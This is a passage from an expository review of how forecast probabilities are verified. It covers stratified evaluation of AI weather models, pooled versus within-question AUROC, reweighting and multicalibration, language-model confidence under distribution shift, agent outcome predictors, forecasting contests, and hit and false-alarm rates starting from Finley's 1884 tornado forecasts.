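Computer scientists have begun to split up the results of AI weather models, which learn from past data instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) introduced software that sorts forecasts by territory (usually a country), world region, national income, and land or water. Each of these groups is a stratum, a subset of cases defined before the outcome is known. Masi and Balestriero applied the software to six models (GraphCast, Keisler's model, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, FuXi and NeuralGCM), using forecasts made every 12 hours in 2020 for up to ten days ahead. None of the models had trained on data from that year.

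They measured the root mean square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses, for two variables. These were the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and geopotential, which describes the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. For GraphCast's temperature forecasts, the gaps between the best and worst strata were as follows:

| Forecasts sorted by | Number of strata | Gap at 3 days | Gap at 10 days |
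|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 231 | 1.07°C | 4.51°C |
| World region | 23 | 0.56°C | 4.08°C |
| National income | 4 | 0.21°C | 2.06°C |
| Land or water | 2 | 0.11°C | 0.12°C |

Some of the difference between the rows comes from the number of values compared, because the highest and lowest of 231 numbers will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of four. Masi and Balestriero therefore repeated the analysis without outlying strata and found much the same pattern. All six models had gaps on every attribute, and FuXi had the smallest gaps in forecasts made about a week or more ahead.

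At 12 hours, four of the six models generally had their largest errors in low-income countries. Surprisingly, by 48 hours all six had larger errors the richer the country, for both variables, and the difference kept growing. Masi and Balestriero call this a bias against high-income countries.

The evidence doesn't support that strong a reading, because raw error doesn't measure skill. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperature varies much more from day to day than in the tropics, so even forecasting the usual temperature for the date would produce larger errors there. As forecasts lose skill over ten days, their errors increasingly reflect how variable the local weather is, so the gap between rich and poor countries would grow even if the models were equally skillful in both. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to compare each country's forecast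 error with the error from using its own climatology as the forecast, as Hamill and Juras recommend. The study also used single-valued forecasts, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

### Easy and hard questions in AI tests

AI researchers usually calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) over a whole test, which mixes easy and hard questions just as the pooled score mixed the islands.

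In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. Its confidence is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second. Its AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, although its confidence can't separate right from wrong answers to either question.

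A formula in Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains the 0.9:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

Here λ is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The example has ten right and ten wrong answers, which make 100 pairs. In 18 of them, both answers are to the same question and the model is equally confident in each, so every pair scores half a point, for 9 points. In the other 82, the model is more confident in the right answer 81 times, which brings the total to 90 out of 100. When a test asks each question only once, λ is zero, so AUROC measures only how well confidence sorts the questions.

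Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt will succeed, in effect scoring the local base rate as Hamill and Juras advise. The "confidence" for each of 192,315 attempts at mathematics problems by the model DeepSeek-R1 was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that had succeeded. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though it can be computed without reading the problem or the attempt. Published AUROCs for methods that predict success from a model's internal activity range from 0.79 to 0.95.

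Bulut then rebuilt one of those methods, which predicts whether an attempt will succeed from the model's activity after only four tokens. It scored 0.849 across problems, close to the published figure, but 0.496, which is chance, within the 22 problems where the model had both succeeded and failed often enough for a test. This is strong evidence that the original score mostly reflected the difficulty of the problems. However, the test covered one fairly small model on mathematics, and a follow-up analysis did find some information about individual attempts, mainly in three of the 22 problems.

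Zhou and colleagues found a less extreme version in five models on mathematics and science questions. With a confidence measure based on token probabilities, AUROC averaged 0.799 over all answers but 0.583 when they compared only answers to the same question. Much of the difference came from questions that a model always or never got right. On questions with mixed results, the measure ranked questions by difficulty only slightly better than it ranked answers to the same question, and the difference was within sampling error.

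Pooling can even reverse a comparison between two methods. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) tested confidence methods on four sets of questions involving sound, images or both. One method was to ask the model MiniCPM to rate its own answers. When they pooled the sets, this self-rating scored 0.698 and their own method scored 0.650. When they averaged the four separate scores, self-rating scored 0.656 and their method 0.660. The model's ratings were higher on the sets it found easier, which raised the pooled score without making the ratings any better at identifying wrong answers within a set.

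Knowing which questions are hard is still useful. Zhou and colleagues used confidence early in an answer to decide how many more attempts to make at each question, and confidence near the end to weight the attempts' votes. They got 79.5% of answers right, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 attempts, and generated 17.6% as much text. But a user choosing between two conflicting answers to the same question needs the within-question AUROC, which can be no better than chance even when the pooled AUROC is high.

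### A model that always says 90%

Pooling can also hide bad calibration, as it did for the model at the law firm. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. On a test with six easy tasks for every hard one, its accuracy is (6 × 95% + 60%)/7 = 90%, so its ECE is zero. For a customer with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, its accuracy is 77.5%. In both settings, the model is underconfident by 5 points on easy tasks and overconfident by 30 on hard ones, but these errors cancel only at the test's six-to-one mix.

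A developer who has recorded results by stratum can predict the new figure. Let uₛ be the share of stratum s among the cases in use and aₛ the model's accuracy on that stratum in the test. Then

accuracy in use = Σ uₛ aₛ.

Here it is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. For a model whose confidence varies, the developer needs the accuracy at each confidence level p. If gₛ(p) is the share of answers in stratum s that received confidence p, and fₛ(p) is the share of those that were right, then

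accuracy at confidence p in use = Σ uₛ gₛ(p) fₛ(p) / Σ uₛ gₛ(p).

The developer can weight each test case by its stratum's share in use divided by the stratum's share of the test, then redraw the reliability diagram with the weighted cases. In the example, easy tasks get a weight of about 0.58 and hard tasks 3.5. The developer shouldn't average the strata's ECEs instead. For the customer's mix, the ECEs of 0.05 and 0.30 average to 0.175, but the ECE of the mix itself is 0.125 because some of the errors still cancel.

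Reweighting makes the estimate less certain because it gives more weight to a small number of cases. With 600 easy and 100 hard test questions, the standard error of the accuracy rises from about 1 percentage point for the original mix to 2.5 for the customer's mix.

It also can't be used when a stratum is missing from the test, since there is no aₛ to put into the formula. If a tenth of the customer's tasks are of a new kind and accuracy on the rest is 77.5%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 80%.

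The formula also fails if accuracy within a stratum changes. This happens in concept shift, such as a change in the tax rules, or when a stratum is so broad that the customer's "hard" tasks are harder than the developer's. For example, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven language models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Grimbly then gave more weight to the hard English questions until English accuracy fell to the African level, and the AUROC gap disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54.

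Difficulty explains only part of the gap. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, more than half of the gap remained, and the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. A question that is easy for a model in English may be hard for it in Amharic. A developer who sorted English test results by difficulty and reweighted them to predict accuracy in Amharic would therefore overestimate it, however carefully they chose the weights.

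### Choosing strata and collecting enough cases

The developer has to define the strata without looking at the outcomes being judged. If "hard" means "the model got it wrong", accuracy on hard tasks is zero by definition and the comparison is useless. Grimbly avoided this by using the error rate of up to 5,226 other models to rate the difficulty of each English question. The estimate of the remaining gap still changed somewhat under a second rating, based on the errors of the other models in the study.

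Strata are useful when accuracy is likely to differ between them and the developer can recognise them in use. Weather services can use season and region because they know the date and place of every forecast. AI developers can record the language, task type and length of each input with similar ease. Stratifying by difficulty is harder because there is no record of how other models did on a new question.

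Each stratum needs its own large sample. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the standard error is 3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish good accuracy from mediocre. Halving the interval takes 400 questions. Combining attributes multiplies the number of strata. Ten languages, five task types and four quarters of the year make 200 strata, and even 100 questions in each would require 20,000 graded answers.

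With many strata, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 languages and the developer tests it on 100 questions in each. More often than not, its score in the worst language will be 84% or lower. The chance that at least one of 20 independent 95% intervals misses the true accuracy is 64%. The developer could use wider intervals, but keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would require intervals of about 9 points either way, which would hide many real failures. It is usually better to treat a bad result as a reason to retest that language with new questions. Real failures will persist in the second test, unlike most that arose by chance.

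### Multicalibration

Instead of looking for failures after training, a developer can require calibration in many groups from the start. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed this in 2018 under the name multicalibration. A system is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, in every group S and at every confidence level v,

| (share of answers in S with confidence v that are right) − v | ≤ ε,

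where ε is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so one question can count as legal, as Amharic and as long. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* is a recent attempt to apply the idea to language models.

The developer searches the graded answers for a group and confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ by more than ε, shifts the confidence of those answers by the size of the gap, and repeats until no such gap remains. Each shift lowers the Brier score over all the graded answers by the share of answers shifted times the square of the gap. Because the score can't fall below zero, the search must end. For the model that always says 90%, one shift lowers its confidence on hard tasks to 60% and another raises it on easy tasks to 95%. On the developer's original mix of tasks, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.075.

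The corrected model stays calibrated when the mix changes. If answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in every group, they are also right 80% of the time in any mixture of the groups, so the developer doesn't need to know the customer's mix in advance, as they would with reweighting.

The guarantee can extend to other kinds of covariate shift. According to a theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), whether calibration carries over depends on how closely the functions that define the groups can reproduce the ratio between how common each input is in the new conditions and how common it was in the old ones. For example, the guarantee holds if a customer asks more legal questions and "legal" is one of the groups, but it may not hold if the customer asks mostly about one obscure statute that no group singles out.

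Like any relabelling, this correction can leave confidence uninformative within a group. The corrected model gives every hard task 60%, so its confidence does not distinguish the hard tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. A developer also cannot verify calibration in a group with few graded answers, however many groups are on the list.

Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, is a more serious limit. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that the usual guarantee covers changes in the inputs, and that extending it to other shifts is not straightforward. The paper's method defines groups by outcomes as well as inputs, and is designed to find predictions whose relationship with the outcome stays the same across conditions. That can help when such a relationship exists. But when a tax rule changes, a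 model that was perfectly calibrated on tax questions in every language can become confidently wrong in all of them.

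## How AI confidence holds up on unfamiliar tasks

An AI system can lose accuracy, calibration or both on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 80% on its developer's test, but its accuracy falls to 50% at a customer's office. If its average confidence also falls to 50%, the model is less useful, but users still know how far to trust it. If its confidence stays at 80%, they will rely on many answers they should have checked. Experiments on distribution shift therefore have to report accuracy and calibration separately. They should also report resolution, because a model can have a low ECE without it.

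### From classifiers to language models

Early research on this problem dealt mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) found that calibration got worse as neural networks made fewer errors, and that a simple correction fitted after training could remove much of the miscalibration. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data, and found that corrections of this kind fell short on such data.

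People can ask a language model about anything, so its developer can't list every way their questions might differ from those in the test. The model may also reason at length before it gives a confidence, and it may write that confidence as a percentage instead of computing one for each category. Training can still make calibration worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small open language model, on school science questions. Its ECE on held-out questions was lowest early in fine-tuning and rose later, while accuracy improved only slightly. The held-out questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the model lost calibration without any distribution shift.

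### Overconfidence on harder questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models how likely their answers were to be right. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, which left them less freedom to pick the most striking result. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other six, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, were ordinary chat models. The questions came from six sets: true-or-false trivia, school science, law-school logic problems, reading comprehension, spotting made-up answers, and life expectancy. The researchers removed every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, which left 6,298.

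On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models tended to be overconfident on the logic problems, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. Removing questions may also have narrowed the gap. Only 86 of the 230 logic problems remained, and if the models tended to fail on the hardest ones, those 86 were easier than the full set.

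Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to guess their age at death. The model must also give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability for any guess. If the person has reached age a and the model guesses k with a margin of r years, the probability is

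Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that someone aged a reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

When the margin narrowed from its widest, 20 years, to its narrowest, one year, the true probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%, but the models' average confidence fell only from 80.5% to 34.2%. The Denver temperature forecasters who answered fixed-width questions like these were overconfident too.

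Psychologists have long found this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues argue that it occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. If they are right, a shift to harder tasks will push any model whose confidence behaves this way towards overconfidence, even if it was well calibrated on the original test.

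The chat and reasoning models guessed almost equally well on LifeEval, where the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%, but their calibration differed greatly.

| Models | Average score | Average confidence | ECE | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
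| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3's slope was very close to 1. The chat and reasoning models have nearly the same average scores, so the chat models' higher ECE reflects worse confidence rather than worse guesses. It is less clear whether reasoning produced the improvement, because the reasoning models also tended to be newer and larger.

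LifeEval is probably easier than most real shifts because each question includes the margin, which indicates how hard the question is. A question about an obscure statute doesn't include any comparable sign of its difficulty.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models don't lower their confidence enough on hard questions, a developer could try training them to. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models, from families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. They defined accuracy as the probability the model would give to the correct option. The questions came from three collections: about 10,000 on academic subjects, 100,000 on medicine and 100,000 on arithmetic. They trained the models on about 90% of a collection and tested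 them on the rest, splitting the questions by topic so that a model might be tested on ophthalmology without having trained on it.

Before this training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.04) with their accuracy on the test topics. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while a small added component produced the trained models' confidence by reading their internal activity. Still, the gain appeared in every model and every collection.

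Yax and colleagues then examined what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. For a question with M options to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M.

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it isn't.

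On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, the order reversed, with 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency, probably because the arithmetic test wasn't very new. The models had trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, and were tested on easy multiplication. The medical test topic, ophthalmology, is much further from the other medical topics.

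Yax and colleagues tested this explanation by trying each trained model on all the collections. When models trained on arithmetic answered arithmetic questions, their confidence tracked accuracy better than consistency, by 0.23 in correlation. On academic and medical questions, their confidence tracked consistency better, by 0.14. The researchers also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its closest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more the models' confidence tended to track consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

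So the models seem to have learned how often they are right on particular topics, much as Weather Service forecasters learned from daily feedback about rain in their own region. This knowledge transferred little to other topics. The models also seem to have learned, earlier in training, to judge how settled their answer is, which they could do for any question.

The evidence for this split is good for the models tested, since the split appeared across model families and in several kinds of analysis. Yax and colleagues didn't test larger models or models that reason before answering, so how those behave is still an open question. A strong correlation between confidence and accuracy also doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because a model whose confidence was always 30 points too high could still have a perfect correlation.

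### Errors that a model makes every time

Consistency doesn't indicate correctness when a model repeats the same error. On many questions in the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of pure guessing, and was far higher on many of these questions.

Suppose a model is asked each of 100 questions in a familiar subject several times, never changes its answer to any of them, and is right on 95. In an unfamiliar subject, it is just as consistent but right on only 70 of 100. A confidence score based on consistency will be about 95% in both subjects, which is 25 points too high in the second. Lowering the score to 70% there would fix the average, but the 30 wrong answers would still get the same score as the 70 right ones. Concept shift also creates errors of this kind, since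 a model can repeat an outdated tax rule as consistently as it did when the rule was in force.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, counted how often models repeated their wrong answers. They had two models from different families answer 100 trivia questions and then generate three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. The other made eight errors, and this happened in two of them. The combined result, six out of 17, is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 60%, so repeated errors are common enough to matter, but the study is too small to show precisely how common they are.

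In the same experiment, the models' stated percentages separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did, with an AUROC of about 0.95 compared with 0.78. Those figures are rough because the models made so few errors. The percentages also depended on how the request was worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, confidence in the same answers changed by 4 to 8 points on average. For a user who trusts only answers with at least 80% confidence, these changes would reverse between 4% and 9% of decisions.

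### From mathematics to science and trivia

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence trained on mathematics holds up on other subjects. Their method makes a model state its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training rewards it for matching the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training rewards it for matching the outcome. Both rewards use the squared error, as in the Brier score. A further reward for correct answers stops the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

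Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 1,000 new mathematics problems and three unfamiliar sets: 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be difficult (SimpleQA). The table shows results for the confidence the models stated after answering. The last column gives skill scores, calculated from the other figures, relative to a forecast that always states the model's own accuracy on that test.

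| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.24 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | −0.04 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.26 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | −2.4 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.23 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.16 |
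| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.31 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | −3.6 |

On GPQA, the larger model's accuracy fell by 24 points but its calibration barely worsened, although 198 questions are too few to measure an ECE of 0.025 precisely. On trivia, its calibration got worse while its resolution, judged by AUROC, improved. The smaller model's confidence on GPQA had little resolution, and a user would have done slightly better by assuming every answer had a 38% chance of being correct than by relying on that confidence.

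On SimpleQA, the models were both inaccurate and poorly calibrated. The larger model's accuracy fell from 82% to 5%, while its average confidence fell from about 80% to at most 45%. This failure isn't visible in the raw Brier scores. The smaller model scored better on SimpleQA (0.163) than on GPQA only because its correct answers were so rare.

A skill of −3.6 is a harsh score, because the reference forecast uses an accuracy that nobody would know before the test. A developer who assumed that the larger model would be right as often as in mathematics, and so gave every SimpleQA answer 82% confidence, would get a Brier score of 0.64. The model's 0.214 is much better. The model did adjust its confidence to the new questions, but not nearly enough.

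Finlay and colleagues also trained the larger model with simplified versions of rival methods. In one of these, CoCA-lite, the model gives its confidence only before it starts thinking. In mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, practically the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance. On the unfamiliar sets, its ECE was 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756, each almost exactly the difference between 80% and its accuracy. Evidently the model gave nearly every answer about 80% confidence, which happened to be close to its accuracy on the mathematics test. A version trained only to answer correctly gave nearly every answer close to 100% confidence. Both versions were about as accurate as the CALIBER model on most of the tests, so the differences in ECE came mainly from their confidence.

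A developer who tests only on familiar problems could easily choose the wrong method. Finlay and colleagues tried swapping the two training targets, so that the model's first estimate had to match the outcome of a single answer and its second had to match the success rate over many answers. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE in mathematics than the original, 0.024 compared with 0.028. But it did worse on all three unfamiliar sets, including SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.529 compared with the original's 0.296.

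### Confidence learned from agreement

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) estimate a model's confidence without the correct answers to training problems, which Finlay and colleagues needed. Their method has the model answer each practice question twice and records whether the two answers agree. It then trains a predictor to estimate the chance of agreement from the model's internal activity, and corrects the predictor's probabilities using further pairs of answers. In use, the model answers each question only once, and the predicted chance of agreement serves as its confidence.

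They tested the method on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. For shifts in language, they used mathematics problems in eight languages, fitting the predictor on one group, such as the Romance languages, and testing it on the others. For shifts in content, they fitted it on one set of questions and tested it on another, using two sets of mathematics questions and three of general questions. The table compares the ECE for shifts in content with the ECE when the practice and test questions came from the same set.

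| Confidence measure | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, different set | General questions, same set | General questions, different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned predictor of agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

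This design isolates calibration unusually well. Both conditions use the same models and test sets, so accuracy barely changes, and only the practice questions differ. In mathematics, switching to a different set of practice questions doubled the ECE of the learned predictor and tripled that of the corrected token probabilities, making them worse than the uncorrected ones. For shifts in language, the learned predictor's ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for raw token probabilities and 0.175 for the percentages the models stated.

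A low ECE again came with modest resolution. When the practice and test questions came from the same set, the corrected token probabilities had the lowest average ECE (0.069) of any method that didn't use correct answers, but their AUROC was only 0.647. Agreement with 100 further answers had a higher ECE (0.090) and an AUROC of 0.836.

Zollo and colleagues prove that with enough practice questions, their confidence will match the true rate of agreement. The proof requires the practice and test questions to come from the same source, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. Nor does it cover correctness, for a reason that they express as an inequality. At any level of confidence,

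|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|.

More practice questions reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is large when a model often repeats the same error. The bottom row of the table gives an idea of the second term's size. A hundred further answers are enough to measure agreement quite precisely, yet the ECE on general questions was still about 0.14.

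### Predicting whether a new agent will succeed

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Running one is expensive, so developers have built predictors that monitor its first steps and stop the run once success or failure looks almost certain. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether the confidence of such a predictor, rather than that of the agent itself, stays calibrated when the predictor is applied to an agent it wasn't trained on.

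Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on 500 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For each agent, he trained the predictor on the other nine and let it stop a run once its confidence in success or failure reached 95%. When it predicted success, its average confidence was only 1.9 points above the actual success rate across all ten agents, but 18.6 points above it for gpt-5-mini. It predicted success for 235 of that agent's runs with an average confidence of 97%, and 78% of them succeeded. When it predicted failure, its confidence was 10.6 points too high overall and 11.1 points too high for claude-opus-4.6, though that last figure is based on only 41 predictions.

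Some of this is label shift, since a weaker agent succeeds less often than those in the training data. Cao corrected for it with each agent's true success rate, much like the correction for the fraud detector's inbox. The overall gap for failure predictions fell from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but the gap for gpt-5-mini's successes fell only from 18.6 to 14.2. Most of the gpt-5-mini gap therefore had another source, which the audit doesn't identify. A developer with a new agent couldn't make this correction in advance, because it requires the success rate that the tests are meant to measure.

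Cao also trained the predictor on eight agents at a time and compared its errors on the two left out. The two errors typically differed by only 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions. The errors for gpt-5-mini and claude-opus-4.6 persisted whichever other agent he left out. So the predictor transferred fairly well to most agents and badly to a few, a difference that does not show in the overall average for success predictions.

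Cao picked out those two errors from 20 combinations of agent and prediction, so the errors needed a fresh test. A test on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, was inconclusive. The predictor was never confident enough to predict a success for gpt-5-mini. It predicted 45 failures for claude-opus-4.6, and its confidence in them was 6 points too high, with an interval from 11 points too low to 26 points too high.

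### Forecasting contests and current models

None of these experiments measured the stated confidence of the strongest models available in late 2026. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the models in the studies by Yax, Finlay and Zollo were much smaller than the leading ones. Newer models may well be better calibrated, as the reasoning models were on LifeEval. But a very accurate model can look calibrated on a familiar test just by being sure of everything. Zollo and colleagues found that the ECE of token probabilities and stated percentages rose steeply on tasks where models were less accurate.

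Forecasting contests come closer to testing current systems under changing conditions. Each season, the organisers ask new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

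Results on a second benchmark are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. This comparison is less direct because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can give useful probabilities for new events, but a contest score combines calibration with resolution, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The forecaster in the earlier example who gave 80% and 20% was overconfident and had a Brier score of 0.19. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 69% and 21% equally often would get the same score. To measure a bot's calibration, someone would have to group its forecasts by probability, as Sangster and Manker did for rain.

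That check would cover the whole bot, not the language model by itself. Metaculus reports in *FutureEval* that most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result using past errors, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. A company that uses the same model without these steps can't assume that the model's confidence will be as good as the bot's.

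## Testing probabilities of rare events

An AI system's most harmful errors may be too rare to change its Brier score or ECE noticeably. Meteorologists have faced a similar problem since 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranged the results in a two-by-two table:

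| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's percentage counted easy forecasts of no tornado and difficult forecasts of a tornado equally, and there were far more of the easy ones.

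### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, or probability of detection, is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. The false-alarm ratio is the share of predicted events that didn't happen. For Finley,

hit rate = 28 / (28 + 23) = 55%

false-alarm ratio = 72 / (28 + 72) = 72%.

A forecaster who always predicts a tornado has a hit rate of 100% but a false-alarm ratio of 98.2%, while one who never predicts a tornado has a hit rate of zero. Because anyone can raise the hit rate by forecasting more events, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises evaluators to use the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio together.

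Finley's critics disagreed about how to weigh hits against false alarms in a single score. Gilbert invented what is now called the equitable threat score, which Hamill and Juras later used for heavy rain. Finley scored 0.216 out of 1 on it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the hit rate and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast a tornado (2.6%), which gave 0.523. Peirce's score is much higher because he divided the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 tornado-free occasions.

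The same trade-off affects tornado warnings today. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, report that the service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes with a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. These targets aren't directly comparable with Finley's results, since a modern warning covers the likely path of one storm. From 2011 the service met its false-alarm goal in nine years out of twelve but kept missing its detection goal. Research that Bewley and colleagues cite suggests that after the tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms by issuing warnings less readily, but Bewley and colleagues couldn't confirm the cause.

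A developer who monitors AI agents for harmful actions faces the same choice. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones catches 90 harmful actions and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its false-alarm ratio is 99.1%, and its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a monitor that never flags anything. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how the work of checking about 10,000 alarms compares with the harm from 90 actions.

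The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss has serious consequences. Probabilities make this unnecessary, because the forecaster can report their actual estimate, say 10%, and an airline that would lose heavily from unexpected fog can decide to act on anything above 5%. But someone then has to check whether the 10% was accurate.

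### The forecaster's dilemma

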